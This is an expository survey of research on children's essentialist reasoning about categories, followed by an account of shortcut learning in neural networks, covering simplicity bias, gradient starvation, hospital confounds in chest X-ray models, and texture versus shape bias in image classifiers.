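With the ratio rule, telling children that one creature was an animal and the other a machine made no difference. Children could use the ratio in an inference, since 15 others who were trained to infer directly from it were right 92 per cent of the time. Undergraduates, by contrast, chose by category 93 per cent of the time with the ratio rule and the animal–machine story, and 85 per cent of the time with the toothed creatures.

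These experiments refute the prediction that a rich story about a category is enough to make four-year-olds rely on it, but they don't show that children this age have no notion of a common nature. The 66 and 78 per cent figures are hard to interpret because matching marks and reasoning about kinds lead to the same choice. With the ratio rule, children had to work out for themselves that two creatures belonged together, and without a name, nothing prompted them to. A child could fail at that step and still expect members of a known kind to be alike inside.

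The difficulty is partly methodological. *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* describes a trade-off between controlling similarity tightly and giving children good conceptual information. Children have years of associations with real animals, but invented ones may mean too little to them. Sutherland (2017) argues that Fisher's studies give little support to similarity over categories, while Ralston and Sloutsky, in *Cue Validity, Feature Salience, and the Development of Inductive Inference*, describe the mechanism as still under debate.

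The age at which children use categories reliably seems to depend on how well they know them. Godwin and Fisher's five-year-olds reliably used the categories of dogs and cows. Sloutsky and colleagues report that a study of children aged three to nine, which used invented but biologically plausible creatures, found a gradual shift towards using categories that most children had made by seven. Gelman now thinks similarity and concepts work together, since looks help a child work out what category a thing belongs to. The evidence fits that view better than either account in its original form. The choices of four-year-olds who hear a name are weak evidence of a belief in essences, because attention to the name could produce many of the same choices.

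### Purpose as the essence

If people do believe in a hidden nature, they may think of it as a purpose. Aristotle held that purpose, or *telos*, makes many things what they are. The philosophers David Rose and Shaun Nichols argue that ordinary people think of animals this way, a view known as teleological essentialism. In their experiments, adults tended to say that a bee whose purpose was no longer to make honey had stopped being a bee, even if its parts were unchanged.

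In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues tested the idea on 40 children aged four to twelve at a museum in Phoenix. The children heard about two doctors who operate on animals, as in Keil's stories. In one version the doctors removed a bee's wings and antennae and lengthened its legs, and the child saw a picture of a spider. In another the bee looked the same but now spun webs to catch insects. Other versions changed both or neither. Each child heard about eight animals, two for each combination, and said whether each was still the same animal.

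A change of purpose multiplied the odds that a child would say "same animal" by 0.22, and a change of looks multiplied them by 0.15. For example, if a child's odds of saying "still a bee" were four to one after an operation that changed neither, they would be slightly less than one to one after an operation that made the bee spin webs. The difference between the two effects was within the margin of error, and neither effect varied clearly with age. The sample was small, though, because the pandemic stopped the study before it reached the planned 60 children.

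The result shows that what an animal does affects what children call it, which is a weaker claim than that purpose is the essence. A bee that spins webs must have acquired some means of making silk, so children may have taken the new activity as a sign that something inside the bee had changed. Looks also had at least as large an effect as purpose, but they should not have mattered if purpose alone made a bee a bee. When asked what each animal is "for" and given two options, children picked the typical answer 96 per cent of the time. This confirms that they knew which animal makes honey, but it is less clear that they thought bees exist to make it.

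The philosopher Eleanore Neufeld has challenged the use of transformation tasks as evidence for teleological essentialism. Rose and colleagues respond that these tasks are among the main evidence for essentialism of any sort, so rejecting them weakens the wider case too. But a critic can accept that the tasks show people believe in some hidden nature and still doubt that they show what people think it consists of. Rose and colleagues allow that people may start with an empty placeholder and only later fill it with a purpose. They suggest testing the idea with cases of animals raised by another species, which involve no surgery.

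### Adults weigh looks and uses too

Adults consider appearance as well as essence. When a creature's looks, inner biology and offspring point to different species, all three affect what adults call it. Even the undergraduates in Sloutsky and colleagues' study went by looks about a quarter of the time when they used the ratio rule to tell two kinds of animal apart, but only 7 per cent of the time when the alternative was a machine.

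Substances show the same mixture. Barbara Malt found in 1994 that the amount of H2O people think a liquid contains does not determine whether they call it water. People judged tea to contain more H2O than swamp water, but they call only swamp water "water". A liquid's source and use also affected their judgements. Everyday use of "water" therefore follows Putnam's account only partly.

### Generic sentences and family experience

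Adults seldom tell children outright that a category has an essence, but they often use generic sentences, which describe a category as a whole, such as "Birds lay eggs". People accept this sentence even though male birds and chicks lay no eggs, so a single counterexample does little to refute it. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie argue that a child who hears such sentences about a group concludes that the group is a real kind, regardless of the sentences' content.

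The main evidence comes from experiments with an imaginary people called Zarpies. Children look through a sixteen-page picture book in which each page shows one Zarpie with a new trait. Some hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Only the form of the sentence differs between the two groups. Those who hear the generic version are more likely to say afterwards that Zarpies are born with such traits, that other Zarpies share them and that a Zarpie could not lack them. The effect lasts at least several days and also occurs in adults.

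Generic sentences had this effect even when they gave an explanation unrelated to birth. In one experiment, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint stripes in it. These children later saw the group as more coherent and its traits as more innate than did children who heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. Adults paid more attention to the content, inferring that traits were innate when the generics gave biological explanations but not when they gave social ones.

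Conversations at home fit this pattern. Parents who used more generics about gender had children with stronger essentialist beliefs about it, even when the sentences went against stereotypes, as in "Girls play football". These studies are correlational, so parents and children could share an outlook for other reasons. The experiments are better evidence about cause, but they often combine in one score the belief that a group is a real kind and the belief that something inside its members makes them alike. The experiments on biological and cultural statements showed that children can hold the first belief without the second, so a higher score need not mean a stronger belief in an inner essence.

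Gelman thinks children learn from language which categories to apply essentialism to, but that language does not create essentialism. Its effect should then vary with the kind of category. Children already expect animals of one kind to share a nature, so generics add little there. Generics can't produce the same belief about chairs and hammers, which give it too little support. Groups of people fall between these extremes, so language should have the most effect on how children think about them.

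A child's own family can also matter. Gelman describes a 2025 study in which Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick asked children aged four to eight whether a child raised by adoptive parents would match the birth parents or the adoptive parents in hair colour, language, personality, interests and intelligence. Children conceived in the traditional way were three times as likely to choose the birth parents as children who were adopted or conceived with a donor. With age, children in the first group chose the birth parents more often, while those in the second group did so less often.

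Whether a more essentialist answer is better depends on the trait. Choosing the birth parents is sensible for hair colour and wrong for language, so a child who learns to distinguish the two has made progress whether the average essentialism score rises or falls. Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick could not tell whether the difference came from what families say, what children observe or what children would like to be true. Community also has an influence. Belief in racial essences rose between ages four and eleven among children in Massachusetts but not among those in Hawai'i, where communities are more diverse.

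### When there is no essence to find

People can draw correct conclusions from a belief in an essence that does not exist. A blackbird's heart is like a flamingo's because the two birds have common ancestors, but someone who thinks all birds contain the same "birdness" will also conclude that their hearts are alike. The belief leads to mistakes when people apply it beyond what ancestry and biology support. For example, six- and seven-year-olds think a child who receives a pig's heart would become slightly more likely to enjoy rolling in mud.

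Believing in a racial essence is a bigger error than believing in a species essence, because species are at least real groups, even without a shared inner ingredient. Gelman reports that most Americans agree that two people of the same race will always be more genetically similar than two people of different races. This is false because people vary as much within racial categories as between them. Someone who looks past a person's clothes and manners to find a racial essence ignores surface cues, as the first test of tracking requires, but isn't tracking a hidden property, because racial essences don't exist.

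Such beliefs are hard to correct, partly because the placeholder is so vague. If two groups turn out to have the same blood, a believer can suppose that they differ in their genes or somewhere else. Social practices can also seem to confirm the beliefs, through what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects. People who think two groups differ deeply may make them dress differently, live apart or learn different ways of speaking. Children then grow up seeing groups that do look and behave differently, and can easily mistake the results of those practices for signs of an inborn nature.

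## How training selects one predictive cue over another

Children learn which features to ignore partly from other people, who name animals and make general statements about kinds. A neural network in training also receives a category name with every example, but the name alone doesn't show which cue to use. If every photograph labelled "cow" shows a cow in a field, the field predicts the label as well as the animal does. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and that can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Animals also solve tasks in ways the experimenter did not intend. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls turned out to be smelling the paint.

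### What gradient descent responds to

A network that chooses between two categories computes a score f(x) for each input x. It answers with the first category if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. Let the label y be +1 for the first category and −1 for the second. The product m = y × f(x), known as the margin, is then positive for a right answer and grows with the network's confidence. The usual measure of error is the log-loss, or cross-entropy, which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write as:

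ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m))

Training uses gradient descent, which moves every weight in the direction that lowers this loss. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to the slope of the loss, 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong category. The slope is 0.5 for a photograph that leaves the network undecided and 0.01 for one that it classifies correctly with 99 per cent confidence.

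A weight changes fastest when it responds to a strong signal that matches the label in many examples the network cannot yet classify. The calculation is the same whether the signal comes from the animal or the grass.

### A background that predicts better than the animal

Suppose half the training photographs show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels, in 95 per cent of them. The network also extracts a reading of the animal itself, which is right 90 per cent of the time. For each kind of animal, errors in the two cues are independent.

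| Background | Animal reading | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |

The cues disagree in 14 per cent of the photographs, and in those the background is right 0.095/0.140 = 68 per cent of the time. The most accurate rule for these data therefore always follows the background and scores 95 per cent. The animal reading affects only the confidence of the answer, which should be 99 per cent when the cues agree and 68 per cent when they don't.

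If the network is then used in a region where the background matches the animal only 5 per cent of the time, its accuracy falls from 95 to 5 per cent. A rule based on the animal reading would still be right 90 per cent of the time. Yet the network learned the more accurate rule for its training photographs, and more photographs from the same source would still favour that rule. They don't show which of the two relations will last, so a developer needs other information to prefer the rule based on the animal.

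### Simplicity bias

If the animal reading is always right, the best predictor ignores the background. Many real tasks are close to this, since a clear photograph of a bird usually shows enough of the bird to identify it. Networks trained on such tasks still rely on backgrounds, and this cannot be because the background improves the best possible prediction.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if the two categories lie on opposite sides of zero, and four if they alternate in five bands.

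Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with 50 cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One cue was simple, and the other 49 were more complex, with five bands each. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue across examples after training, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Scrambling all 49 others had no effect. Networks trained on data without the simple cue reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex cues.

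Four standard image networks learned to classify images that each showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. All four relied entirely on the digit, even though one of the networks scored 95.4 per cent when trained on the vehicles alone.

In both experiments the cues never disagreed during training, so nothing in the data favoured the harder one. The third experiment is stronger evidence of a bias towards the simple cue. That cue was right only 95 per cent of the time, while every complex cue, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still scored only 94 to 95 per cent on new examples, and their score fell to 50 per cent when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. A wide search over training settings did not fix this.

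Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that what an image classifier learns from two predictive cues depends on whether the easier one has exceptions in the training set. Each picture had a digit in one half and a harder cue in the other. The harder cue always matched the label, while the digit matched it in 100, 99 or 95 per cent of training images. When the digit always matched, accuracy was zero on the combination of category and digit that the classifier handled worst (worst-group accuracy). When the digit matched in 99 or 95 per cent of images, the networks learned the harder cue, and a probe of their internal features recovered it almost as accurately as a network trained on that cue alone.

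A network can learn the intended cue and still rely more on another. Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds shown on land or water backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
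|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised birds about equally well once the background was removed. They had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of this ability may predate the bird training. However, the experiment with digits shows that a network without this pretraining can also learn a harder cue from exceptions. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks still retain the misleading cue in their internal features even after learning the intended one well.

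*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains why the amount of data affects which cue a network learns. It treats learning as compression, which favours the rule with the shortest total description. That total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to record the labels once the rule is known. A rule based on the background that is right 95 per cent of the time leaves about 0.29 bits to record per photograph, while a perfect rule based on the animal leaves none. If the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, a figure chosen only for illustration, its total becomes shorter after about 35,000 photographs. In the paper's experiments, networks moved between cues in the order this theory predicts. More data can also do harm by leading a network to learn a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere.

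Simplicity bias sometimes helps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, a variant that learns several cues at more similar rates, on images of digits with an added pixel that reveals the label. Standard gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant cue, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

The source of simplicity bias is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove that the bias exists in one small class of networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rival view that it comes from how networks are built rather than from gradient descent, since even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions.

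### Gradient starvation

Learning one cue can also slow the learning of another. In the example with a perfect animal cue, every photograph starts with an influence of 0.5, and all of them push the animal weight in the right direction. Only 95 per cent of the photographs push the background weight in the right direction, and the other 5 per cent push it in the wrong direction, so the net push is 90 per cent. The network therefore learns the background first if its signal is more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as strong as the animal's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of this form for early training.

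Suppose the network has learned to give 95 per cent probability to the animal that the background suggests. A photograph with the usual background then has an influence of 0.05, and one with the wrong background has an influence of 0.95. The average push on the animal weight is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start. The animal cue is as informative as before, but the network now learns it about five times more slowly. Half of this push comes from the exceptions. Without them, the push would keep shrinking towards zero, which may be why even 1 per cent of exceptions made such a difference in the work of Kirichenko and colleagues.

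*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger cue and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. The stronger cue starves the weaker one if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one predictive cue can weaken what a network learns about another. Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for two interacting cues of unequal strength, under assumptions that approximate very wide networks.

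The same effect appeared in a network trained to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift left a gap of 0.1 between the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

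In another experiment, a network learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training pictures. The network's accuracy was 94.6 per cent on average but 40.4 per cent on the group where it did worst. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2 per cent, so the training pictures contained evidence that ordinary training had not used.

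Their test with coloured digits is weaker evidence for starvation because colour was the better predictor of the label, as the background was in the first cow example. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images, while the digit's shape could predict it at most 75 per cent of the time, since the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong. Accuracy fell from 91.1 per cent in training to 23.7 per cent when the colours were mostly reversed, but even the best classifier for the training data would have relied on colour.

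Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. Once a network learns to find the arrow, it can answer every exercise and has little to gain from learning chess. Geirhos and colleagues note a similar effect in animals, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well.

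### Why exceptions may not correct the network

Puli and colleagues show that even long training may not correct a network whose learning is slowed by starvation, although the exceptions keep changing its weights. They trained a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and matched the label's sign in 90 per cent of the examples. The remaining 298 were random noise.

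The model reached 100 per cent accuracy in training. On test data where the large cue matched only 10 per cent of the time, it scored below 40 per cent, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

Because the shortcut's values are so large, a small weight on it is enough to classify most examples confidently. The model can then memorise the exceptions, where the shortcut is wrong, by their noise, which differs from one example to the next. Many combinations of weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent on the log-loss moves towards the one that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights overall. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough shortcut and few enough exceptions, this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue.

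Something similar may have happened in Shah and colleagues' third experiment, where training accuracy exceeded 98 per cent although the simple cue was right only 95 per cent of the time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur described a related effect in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). Classifying more examples by the intended cue requires larger weights, so training can keep the weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the intended cue mainly for the exceptions.

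### How predictive and how available a cue is

Shah's simple cue and Puli's large one were both easy for a network to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers generated inputs from two cues and multiplied the size of one without changing its predictivity. Because the cues were correlated, even the best classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did.

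Networks relied too heavily on a shortcut that was 64 times larger than the intended cue, even though the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and the intended cue 90 per cent. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, whose output is not proportional to their input, than in purely linear ones.

For wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for which cue has more influence. Let a be a cue's availability and μ a number that rises with its predictivity. The more available cue, numbered 1, has more influence when

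a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the more reliable one.

In pictures, a cue can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if it was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, the network was more sensitive to the background than the best classifier would be. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat. Backgrounds may therefore become shortcuts partly because they fill so much of a photograph.

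Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks are largely free of this bias, but Puli's linear model relied on a shortcut. The results probably differ because Hermann's inputs contained only the two cues, so a linear model had no extra noise it could use to memorise exceptions. A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are also hard to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

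### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

When the hidden property is a disease, the misleading cue can be where or how the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Each system is an environment, a source of data within which the relation between a cue and the label is stable. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

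The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients only by whether they came from Mount Sinai or NIH gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. On the combined set, the network could raise its score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

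A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token's style varies between hospitals, so it can reveal the source, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source on their own.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates cause the problem, Zech and colleagues selected training sets with the same overall rate of 5 per cent but different rates at the two hospitals.

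| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The hospital cue raised the network's score on internal test data but made it worse on external data. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the internal and external scores differed significantly in both unbalanced sets. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, where the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, a network could distinguish ward patients from emergency patients with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

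In early work on COVID-19, developers often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so a network could classify the images by their source alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Performance dropped by a similar amount even when both groups came from one region of Spain.

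DeGrave and colleagues then applied the first test of tracking by changing an image's appearance while the disease stayed the same. They swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the predicted odds.

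Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut, because some cues occur at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their datasets. Treatment can also leave a misleading cue. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by inserting a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without, so it performed better on patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

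### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models trained on much larger collections of images show similar behaviour. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a program that adds a chosen abnormality to a normal chest X-ray, and uses it to test existing models. In every model, adding one abnormality changed the predicted probability of all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for hernia. Adding a lung mass raised one general-purpose X-ray model's predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of this may be reasonable, since diseases can occur together, and an artificial edit can change more than intended. But the effect is hard to justify for unrelated conditions, and a model trained only on NIH images showed less of it.

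Models that handle both text and images can use the same kinds of cue. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts behind its answers was "wiring", which included pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor was already concerned about the patient, much as surgical ink does in photographs of skin lesions.

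Developers can remove a shortcut only if they know about it, and some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. Careful data collection seems to help with some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

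The risk is greatest when a model moves between very different hospitals. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), developers of tuberculosis and pneumonia screening for poorer regions typically train a model at a large referral centre and transfer it to district hospitals or mobile units. If the centre's scanner stamps a code in the corner of every image, a model that has learned to rely on the code can fail at a clinic whose scanner stamps a different one or none.

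On medical exams, models can rely on a question's text instead of its image. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models questions from Japanese healthcare licensing exams, with and without the images. For proprietary models, the images raised scores by 5.7 percentage points on questions for physicians and 39.8 on those for public health nurses. Models built for medicine made little visible use of the images and still answered many questions correctly without them.

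A correct answer without the picture isn't necessarily a fault, since the text may contain enough information, but it doesn't show that the model can read an X-ray. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reduces this ambiguity by using 60 Italian questions that explicitly require the image. When the researchers replaced the images with blank placeholders, the accuracy of four general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 fell by 2.4 to 27.9 percentage points, so the least affected model answered almost as well without the images as with them.

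## What image classifiers use: texture, local shape and global shape

A chest drain or a scanner's stamp is separate from the disease a network is supposed to detect, but even a photograph that shows only one object contains several cues a network can use. A picture of a cat contains the texture of its fur, the local shape of parts such as an ear or a paw, and the global shape those parts form together. Researchers used to assume that image networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. By 2018, some findings suggested otherwise. Networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but little texture.

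### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. In the first tests, the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. However, ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so the networks might have failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar. A fairer test needed images that kept the general look of a photograph.

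The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant texture was a close-up of skin, and the bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined an object with a texture by adjusting an image until its layout matched the object picture and its surface statistics, such as which small patterns occur together, matched the texture picture.

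Ten people viewed 1,280 of these images for a fifth of a second each, then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. They left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category and calculated the shape bias of each person or network as:

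shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images assigned the shape's category, and n_t is the number assigned the texture's category. Neither number includes images assigned any other category.

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People almost always said "cat", while the networks usually output "elephant". The claim that image networks are biased towards texture comes from this experiment.

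Two controls tested how far the result depended on the method. In the first, a new group of people told to ignore texture answered almost the same way as the original participants, who had probably been going by shape already. Another group, told to ignore shape, still showed a substantial shape bias. In the second, the researchers cut an object's silhouette out of a texture picture instead of using style transfer. People again went by shape, but the networks were less biased towards texture than before, so the size of the gap between people and networks depends partly on how the conflicting images are made.

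### Training on restyled images

Training does little to make a network learn shape when texture is enough to predict the labels, as it often is on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and had no information about how the patches were arranged. The right label was among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

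To make texture useless for classification, the researchers gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur might have the brushwork of a landscape. The surface of an object no longer indicated its label, but its outline usually survived. The small-patch network reached only 10 per cent accuracy on these images, even after training on them. An unmodified ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent, so the task was solvable for a network that could combine information across the picture.

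Training on the restyled images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The training and test images used different style-transfer methods, so the network had not just learned to ignore the effects of one method. It also handled most kinds of distortion, such as noise and low contrast, better than the ordinary network did, though not blur. The same architecture can therefore rely on texture or shape, depending on its training data.

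Training on restyled images carried over to ordinary images better than the reverse. A network trained on restyled images had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, while a network trained on ordinary images scored 16.4 per cent on restyled ones. Ordinary training still gave 92.9 per cent on ordinary images, so shape did not fully replace texture. Training on both sets and then on ordinary images alone gave the best results, raising the accuracy of the network's first guess from 76.1 to 76.7 per cent.

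### Cropping, colour and blur

Training a classifier on pictures repainted in another style, such as a cat in the style of a landscape, can produce a shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that more natural changes to the training pictures can also produce one.

To test whether convolutional networks have special difficulty with shape, researchers trained them on large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H built from little S's. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the texture bias must come largely from what networks learn on ImageNet.

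One cause is augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures so that a network sees more variety. A standard method crops each picture at random and may keep as little as 8 per cent of it, so a crop of a cat can show plenty of fur and no outline. When the researchers cropped every picture around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. They then went back to random crops and added other changes one after another. The table gives shape and texture answers as a percentage of all conflict images.

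| Training, with changes accumulating | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colour, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops that keep at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

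In the first row, the shape bias is 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. It excludes the remaining 40 per cent of images, on which the network's answer matched neither cue. That share barely changed from the first row to the last, so shape answers replaced texture answers. This shift lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful evidence.

The type of network and the training task made less difference. A network that replaced convolution with attention, which weights nearby information by its content, had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 for a matched convolutional network. One network trained without labels had a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, but a network trained with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4.

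Networks with a texture bias can still represent shape. A probe of AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape category of conflict images 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture category 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Shape was harder to recover from the later layers, which produce the answer. As with the probes of BERT, these results do not measure how much the network's output depended on the information the probe found.

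### Transformers and models trained with captions

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to share information among all of them, even in its early layers, which might help it use global shape. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found a higher shape bias in a transformer than in convolutional networks. But across the full pattern of errors, including answers that matched neither shape nor texture, a ResNet was more like people than the transformer was.

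*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people and also found a higher shape bias in transformers than in most convolutional networks. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, raised shape bias even more, and stronger training raised it further. This brought the networks' scores on conflict images closer to people's but did not make their vision more human in general. They became more vulnerable to ordinary image damage, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 per cent.

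*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87 per cent, the highest among these studies, for a very large transformer trained on about four billion images and then on ImageNet. The model differs from earlier networks in both size and training data, so the result does not show which difference raised the score.

Training with captions also seems to increase shape bias. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, which usually name the object rather than its surface. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), networks trained with captions had a higher shape bias than similar networks trained with labels, by 7 points in one design and 12 points in the other, but the highest score among the caption-trained networks was 46.4 per cent. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP's shape bias weakens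 after further training on ImageNet, unless that training still matches images with text. This supports the view that shape bias depends on the training task as well as the pictures.

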